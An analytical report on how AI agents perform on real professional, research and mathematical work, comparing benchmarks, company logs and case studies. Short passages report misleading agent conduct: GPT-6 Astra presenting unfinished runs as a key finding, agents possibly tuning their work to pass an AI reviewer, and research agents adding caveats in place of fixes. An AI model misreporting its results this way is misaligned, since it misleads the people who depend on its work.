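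Most of the work still falls short. In the first round, judges described 45.6% of the failures as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete, and some projects failed in more than one way. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center also published Fable 5's advertisement and floor plan, and concluded that a client would accept none of the three.

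Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones, so a time horizon describes these results poorly. Current agents still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### Why AI judges overrated the work

Having people inspect 240 projects for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge, an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge's threshold on work by four earlier models until the judge passed about the same share as people had, 3.3%. It then used the judge on two models that were not used in the tuning.

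The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which were 2.9 and 2.3 times the shares that people accepted. It passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, but people had accepted only 15, so at least 28 of its approvals were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of 45 were wrong. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help track which models are improving, but not how much of their work a client would accept.

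The Center's explanation is that judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. One client supplied a scanned plan of a home and asked for a clean floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive image with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see these faults, but a judge that can't operate the software reliably may look only at the image. Agents are weak at using such software, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults that AI workers leave.

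The tuning may also have contributed. People had rejected nearly all the work by the earlier models, and much of it was probably easy to reject. The judge could match the overall pass rate on that work without being good at telling sound work from work that only looks sound. The critic may have contributed too. The newer agents had revised their work until an AI reviewer approved it, so they may have fixed mainly the faults that an AI judge detects. The Center didn't test either possibility.

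AI judges should improve as agents get better at using software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents being judged are improving too, so researchers would need to compare AI judges' verdicts with people's again for each generation of models.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its employees' jobs. The idea came from Anson Ho, a researcher there, who tried to hand over his work to agents in February 2026 and found that they failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger test in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

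Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about the same background information as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

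Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgement or infer a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but drew a chart so full of information that its message was hard to find.

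Work can look complete and still be wrong. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose one of the tested models answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 18 wrong and ran out of tokens on 22. Its accuracy was 77% on the questions it finished, but only 60% if the blanks count as wrong. A weaker model that reasons more briefly could then score higher. A careful researcher would inspect the blank answers, raise the token limit and rerun those questions. Astra's experiment ran and produced numbers, so a check only for finished output would have passed it.

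In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest. Again, none met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own work will not reliably fix these faults.

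GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so two models can do equally well on them and still differ in judgement. Chance may explain some of the gap, since each model attempted only 11 tasks, once each. If a task's score typically varied by 20 points between attempts, the difference between the two averages would typically vary by about 8.5, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap.

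Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the test look harder than Epoch's work as a whole. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that every model will fail all the remaining tasks.

### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

Other tests of professional work give more favourable results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's test, *GDPval*, from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. They judged that the best models of the time were already approaching the quality of experts' work. In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5%.

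OpenAI has since developed an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and generated 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduced a test of multi-step professional tasks, to which outsiders can submit new ones. Clauday's blog post of the same name (2026) gives the June results. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness did best overall, passing 26.2% of the tasks. The pass rate on the hardest tier was 2.6%.

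In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the test's partial-credit measure, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks, about 7% of the test, on which a fallback model was used. Fable would have needed to score about 75 points above its average on those nine to close the gap, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain Astra's lead.

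### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the difference comes from partial credit. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently. The agent would average 82% on a test that gives credit for each requirement, as Epoch's does, but only 14% (0.82^10) on one that gives credit only for meeting all ten, as the Remote Labor Index does. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same jobs, so complete successes are more common than 14%.

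All-or-nothing grading also magnifies small differences. An agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time would complete 35% of the jobs, two and a half times as many as the first agent, though its partial-credit score would be only eight points higher. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, a serious factual error such as an invented citation reduces a submission's main score to zero. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on that test, a much wider margin than its 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam.

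Performance also depends on how fully the instructions describe the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they received more context, and the legal test supplies a detailed brief for each assignment. A freelance client may specify the stone and the metal for a ring but rely on the designer to know what a well-made prong looks like. The models Epoch tested also struggled when they had to work out for themselves what made a good chart or an informative experiment.

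The judges also apply different standards. Those for the Remote Labor Index ask whether a client would accept the work in place of a professional's, while Epoch asks whether the work meets the standard for its own staff. Replacing the judges with software can also change the result. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than those experts agreed with one another.

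Even the ranking of models depends on which jobs a test includes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Its own test has 206 tasks in fields where the researchers expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this test despite doing badly at software engineering, but was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work.

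## Records of agents at work inside companies

The models in Epoch AI's test had no human help, whereas employees who use agents at work choose which tasks to hand over, explain what they meant when an agent goes wrong, and can stop a run that is going badly. Company logs show agents under these ordinary conditions and on far more tasks than a test can cover. But researchers don't control which tasks the agents get, and the company is usually judging its own product.

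### How OpenAI counts successes

The most detailed records are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier searched the sessions for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, then counted how often the agent succeeded and how often someone intervened. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who maintain its infrastructure, so a "research task" can be fairly routine engineering.

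OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 70%. The excluded tasks also probably differ from the rest. If an agent repairs a broken script, the next run shows whether the repair worked, but the logs may never show whether it was right to recommend one experiment over another. The reported rates therefore probably describe easily checked work better than work that depends on judgement.

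The classifier may also accept faulty work, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did with freelance projects. Looking for later evidence of the outcome should help, since someone may have found the fault by then. Still, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

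### Success by length and type of work

OpenAI published a second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The November report used an updated method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with September's.

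Success varied even more by type of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's report with two that appear in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
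| Writing code for inference (running trained models) | 25% |

OpenAI also gave success rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October. According to TechRadar, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

An agent that monitors a training run mostly reads existing measurements and reports anything unusual. An agent that writes inference code can fail in more ways, because the code has to be correct, fast on particular hardware and compatible with a large existing system. Task length may also explain some of the spread, if writing inference code usually takes longer than checking on a run.

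These differences make the rise since March harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they delegate. Its September report found that agents' work on technical help and on monitoring runs grew notably between January and August. These two types of work have the highest success rates in the table, so some of the improvement could come from easier assignments.

Only a very large shift in the mix of tasks could explain the whole rise. If agents did only monitoring, with a constant success rate of 79%, and inference code, with a constant rate of 25%, monitoring would have to go from none of the tasks to 39% of them to raise the overall rate from 25% to 46%. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them more, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Without a fixed set of tasks, we can't tell which effect was larger.

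Google has published less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, concludes that AI is not significantly accelerating Google's AI research from end to end, but that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. The release included a chart of success by task length much like OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

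### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes and the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used charts from Google and OpenAI to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compared these with projections from METR's chart of time horizons, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The projections were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. Naam concluded that the benchmarks badly mislead people about what agents can do in real research.

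The projections are uncertain. Because the rule of thumb is exponential, an error of five points in a model's score would double or halve its projected horizon. But part of the gap exists without extrapolation. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours on METR's chart, which is already 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

A large part of the gap may come from differences in how METR and the companies measure human time. METR times people who are new to each task, while a company might estimate a job at 20 minutes because its own specialist takes that long. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates reflect specialists' speed, and specialists are ten times as fast as newcomers (Naam's upper limit), the gaps shrink from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. If the estimates reflect an ordinary skilled worker's speed, the correction is smaller. Its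 size is a guess because nobody timed specialists on these tasks.

Workplace requests are also less clear than test questions. Lee notes that what needs doing may be unclear and that goals can change partway through. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that few of its tasks set tight limits on resources. At an AI company, a badly launched training run can waste scarce computing time, so an agent there needs a kind of care that METR's tasks seldom require.

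Requests that are impossible or too vague to satisfy matter most at high success rates. If they make up 15% of the total, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8/0.85), but on only 59% to reach 50%. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment is useful for finding out what an agent can do with clear instructions, but a manager deciding what to delegate should leave the bad requests in, because staff will go on making them.

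The choice of 80% also has a large effect. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates OpenAI published for each month gives rough horizons at both levels. The calculation uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
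| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the task length at which agents succeed half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The difference between the two measures shows that his conclusion about slow progress depends on the level of reliability he chose.

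The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the success rates because they lie far below the two ranges of task length used to calculate them. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen only from 2.2 to 2.3 hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and the one calculated here doesn't.

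Naam is right that people shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand over without checking on it. The company data are weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong for METR's own tasks. Specialists' speed, unclear requests and the selection of work could explain most of the 33-fold gap, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

### How long agents work and who watches them

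Records of agent use show a much larger change than records of success. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual Codex users made at least one request for work that would take a person over half an hour. The share was 70.2% for work over an hour and 25.6% for work over eight hours. An AI model estimated these lengths from the transcripts, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional.

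These figures count users instead of tasks, and they include requests that the agent didn't complete. Someone who makes 100 requests a month is in the 25.6% if just one of them is long, so far less than a quarter of the requests may have been for a day's work. The figures are good evidence that people now try to delegate long jobs, but they don't measure how long a job agents can finish.

Inside OpenAI, each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day by October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once during their busiest periods. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day, more than 50% higher than in September, and use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000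 a day.

At 5.7 agent-days, a researcher is responsible for about 46 hours of agent work every day. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours could give each agent-hour about ten minutes of attention. Most of the work must therefore happen with nobody watching, though a person can still supervise it by inspecting the result afterwards or answering the agent's questions. Long running times also don't show that the work succeeded, since six hours spent on a mistaken approach add as much to the total as six hours spent on a good one.

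Anthropic measures autonomy by the share of work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's figure is the share of its research work that agents led, with supervision allowed, while OpenAI's is the share of delegated tasks that agents finished alone. If a company's researchers chose to delegate only a few simple tasks, agents might finish nearly all of them and still lead very little of its research. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI.

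Agents can speed up research without being fully autonomous. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Naam describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The size of AI's contribution is therefore in dispute, but the acceleration happened while people at the company still supervised every measured task.

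### What a person adds to an agent's work

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. These statements can both be true because the definition assumes human direction. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

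A supervisor can raise the success rate by checking a job in stages. Suppose a job has four stages and the agent gets each right 77% of the time. Working alone, it finishes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.77⁴), the same as OpenAI's October rate. The alternatives below assume that the agent has the same chance of success when it redoes work.

| What the person does | Chance that the job succeeds | Stages the agent works through, on average |
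|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 4 |
| Checks the finished job and has all of it redone once if it is wrong | 58% | 6.6 |
| Checks every stage and has a faulty one redone once | 80% | 4.9 |
| Checks every stage but notices only half of the faults | 54% | 4.5 |

Checking every stage works better than checking at the end because a fault in one stage doesn't force the agent to repeat the other three. It also uses less of the agent's time. The benefit falls quickly if the reviewer misses faults and disappears if the agent keeps making the same mistake. In that case the reviewer has to do more than say the stage is wrong, such as explain what the agent misunderstood or do the stage themselves.

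When an agent is much better at some parts of a job than others, a person can greatly improve the chance of success by taking over one part. Suppose a job requires writing inference code and then monitoring a training run. At OpenAI's success rates of 25% for the code and 79% for the monitoring, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time if the rates applied independently. If a person wrote the code correctly and left the monitoring to the agent, the job would succeed 79% of the time. The person would still do the harder part, but the agent would save them hours of watching the run.

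This arrangement is worthwhile only if checking the agent's work is much quicker than doing it, as is often the case with software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a team that used agents to rewrite STAR, a program that matches short pieces of genetic sequence to their place in a genome. To check the new version, the team ran both programs on 10,000 sequences from yeast cells and found that their results agreed more than 99.8% of the time. This comparison didn't require reading every line of the new code. But it couldn't show whether the original program's method was scientifically sound, and the agents couldn't reliably judge that either.

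People also contribute by changing an agent's direction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the two research agents that left over half of their budget unspent had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. They proposed some directions that impressed the papers' original authors, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. By the end of the first day they had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviewers found problems, the agents mostly added caveats. A researcher who checked on them that first evening could have told them to get better data before dropping an idea. The experiment didn't test such help, so it is unclear how much it would have improved the papers.

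OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour in building its models. They said people came up with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one of them had the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

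Researchers seem to value this kind of help highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than have the help of a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. But their employer makes the model, and they stated this preference without having to give anything up. The poll also compared the model and the engineer as assistants. An agent that fails at half of its longer assignments could still be the more useful assistant if it is fast, always available and easy to correct, but it would be a poor replacement for the engineer on unsupervised work.

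None of these records measures how much human intervention raises success. Suppose 30 of 100 long tasks succeed, 16 of them after someone stepped in. Without help, the agent might have failed all 16 or completed them all, so intervention added anywhere from 0 to 16 successes. People may step in most often when an agent is struggling, which would make help look less effective than it is. They may also abandon hopeless runs and help with promising ones, which would make it look more effective. A company could measure the effect by choosing at random which tasks a researcher may help with and comparing the results, including the time the researcher spent.

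## Case studies of agents on large tasks

OpenAI's logs cover many tasks but contain little detail about how each one went, and the longest tasks in its published success rates would take a person eight hours. Case studies follow a single large job in detail. To judge a case study, we need to know what people contributed, what the agents did, which tools and checks they had, and how long people would have needed for the same work.

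### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. Papers written for people skip obvious steps and cite earlier work, but a formal proof has to include those steps and can use earlier results only if someone has formalized them too.

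In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents, running a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote it in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told them what to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem.

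The agents also relied on much earlier human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalization projects. Their harness used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University helped build. In the first attempts, without Prove2Me, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. This suggests that the platform mattered a great deal, although Anthropic ran no controlled comparison and the final proof reused some work from the failed attempts.

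Prove2Me divides a proof into "cards", each with one statement and links to the statements it depends on. An agent can prove a card by assuming those statements, even if nobody has proved them yet. For example, one agent can show that A follows from B and C while two others work on B and C. The platform tracks these dependencies, so an agent can look up what still needs proving, according to the Columbia group DAPLab (2026). The run generated about 6 billion output tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 6,000 times, so no single agent could have kept the whole job in its context.

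Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't flag false statements, so before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about one case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Both were Claude agents, so a second check helped even without a more capable reviewer.

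The agents were poor at estimating how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. An agent estimated that another step would take weeks, and it took two hours and sixteen minutes. The research agents that stopped with over half their budget unused may have had a similar problem, since an agent that overestimates the remaining work could abandon a project it has time to finish.

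Prove2Me checks each card separately, so Anthropic also had to check that they fitted together. It recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. The build would have failed if the proof had relied on any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

The obvious human comparison is Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But the two projects have different aims. The Imperial team plans to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, and to do so by 2029. It writes general, readable code that others can reuse. The agents proved everything, but often only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs.

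The agents' code is also hard to maintain. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant changing 26% of the proof files. The agents proved each card in isolation, which let them work in parallel but also led them to write so many duplicates. They produced a correct formal proof in eleven days, but a library that mathematicians could use would have taken longer.

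Smaller projects need far less computing power. In another Anthropic experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for formal mathematics, took on a much longer human proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the theorem lists all of them. About 100 authors published the proof in several hundred articles, mostly between 1955 and 2004, according to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* gives its length as 15,000 pages.

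In October 2026, Axiom reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

No human team has formalized the whole classification. In a discussion archived by the Lean Community (2024), one user thought the proof was so long that asking people to formalize it would be hopeless, but suggested it as a challenge for AI because the arguments need less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem. The best human precedent is the formalization of one part of the classification, the odd order theorem, whose original proof filled 255 pages. Georges Gonthier and colleagues reported in 2013 that this had taken six years. At that pace, the full proof's 15,000 pages would take about 350 years. This estimate is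 rough because Gonthier's team also had to build much of the basic library it needed.

Axiom has also described how it organised the formalization of the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff imposed a partial hierarchy and let agents find their own tasks within it. One of Axiom's Lean experts also taught the agents what good formal mathematics looks like.

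Mathematics suits this kind of teamwork because a lemma states exactly what has been proved, so one agent can use another's lemma without knowing how the proof works. Similarly, the controlled studies of several agents found that teams did best on jobs that split into independent parts.

### What a proof checker can miss

Lean is one of the most reliable verifiers an agent can use, but it isn't infallible. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that allowed Lean to prove false statements, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's ordinary evaluator and its faster compiled code gave different answers about the same text. These answers contradicted each other, so Lean could prove anything from them, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Proofs that use compiled code in this way normally depend on an extra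 axiom, which Anthropic's check for the three standard axioms should have caught.

Separately written checkers provide further protection. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

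A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not match the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, but a mathematician who studies the paper may be reading an argument that Lean did not check.

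### Hundreds of results from single prompts

The formalization projects needed elaborate harnesses, but OpenAI's next release suggests that agents can often discover new mathematics without one. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

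The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of efficient computation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Her years can't be compared directly with the model's hours, because she also did other research in that time and the model could have learned from published work on the problem. Still, many experts had tried and failed to prove the conjecture.

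OpenAI had used far more agents for Navier–Stokes, according to figures in International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

| Job | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion |
| Formalizing the finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Not given |
| OpenAI's result on the Euler equations, a related fluid problem | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not given |
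| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalize it | About 130 billion |
| An average result from October | Usually 1 | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation | Not given |

Mowshowitz presumes that the same model produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results. If so, a single copy of the model could solve many open problems, and OpenAI chose to use thousands of copies on a harder one. That doesn't show that Navier–Stokes needed 10,000 agents, because the larger team also had a much larger budget.

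A long search within a model's own reasoning can do some of what a harness does. According to Mowshowitz, the reasoning behind the October results shows that the model spent much of its effort checking its own work. In Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar point about an earlier OpenAI result, which disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May. He thinks the real technical news is that the model searched systematically through reasoning alone, whereas earlier tools had needed intricate scaffolding to do this.

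Only a few months earlier, people had supplied part of this persistence. In February, OpenAI (2026) entered First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished answers, and its staff steered the model by hand. The company judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, and later decided that another it had thought correct was wrong. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI said in an updated report that it could now tackle such problems with a simple prompting strategy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one successful proof was meant to make the model put in enough effort. For the same purpose, an October prompt told the model that it should solve the problem even if it was "open".

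The formalization projects show the limits of internal search. A model can check an argument internally, but it has to run Lean to confirm that Lean accepts the code, and thirteen million lines of code won't fit in any context window. Elaborate harnesses are therefore most useful when a task needs information from outside the model or produces more material than the model can hold, which may not be true of a single difficult proof.

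OpenAI did not publish the prompts it used with the October harness, so outsiders can't see how much guidance a "single prompt" contained. Sutherland thinks people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

Checking the results took much more human effort than producing them. OpenAI had formalized only about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

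### What a published success leaves out

One checked success proves that something is possible. The agents that formalized Fermat's theorem, for example, proved that agents can keep a project coherent for 11 days. But one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Suppose a company's model has a 2% chance of solving any given open problem. If the company tries 200 of them, it has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). An announcement about that success would look the same if the model could solve nearly everything.

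OpenAI's October release is unusually informative because it includes the number of attempts. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't quite a success rate, because one family can contain several results and some results are progress on a problem rather than a solution. OpenAI also published only results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Several mathematicians suspect that the model devised some of the problems itself, which would make the set less representative of questions that people want answered.

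Failed attempts also use computation. If each one took three hours too, the release used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per family. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten earlier results at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Sutherland wants the company to publish the October failures as well, which would let researchers see what the solved problems have in common.

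A single success can't show what caused it either. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that the Erdős result might be due to a better model, a search through many problems, an unexpectedly easy problem or better elicitation. A mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. The new model was therefore not essential, although anyone who repeats the work already knows that the conjecture is false, while much of the earlier human effort had gone into trying to prove it true.

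Companies have commercial reasons to publicise successes. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes difficult mathematics as a form of marketing for OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI started its effort on the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Mathematics also suits publicity because the proof checker Lean can settle whether a proof is correct. Successes in few other kinds of work can be announced as convincingly, so famous successes are a poor sample of the work people want agents to do.

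### Running a shop

In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. No program can check a shopkeeper's decisions the way a proof checker checks a proof, and customers have reasons to work against the shop. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs, an AI company, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesalers.

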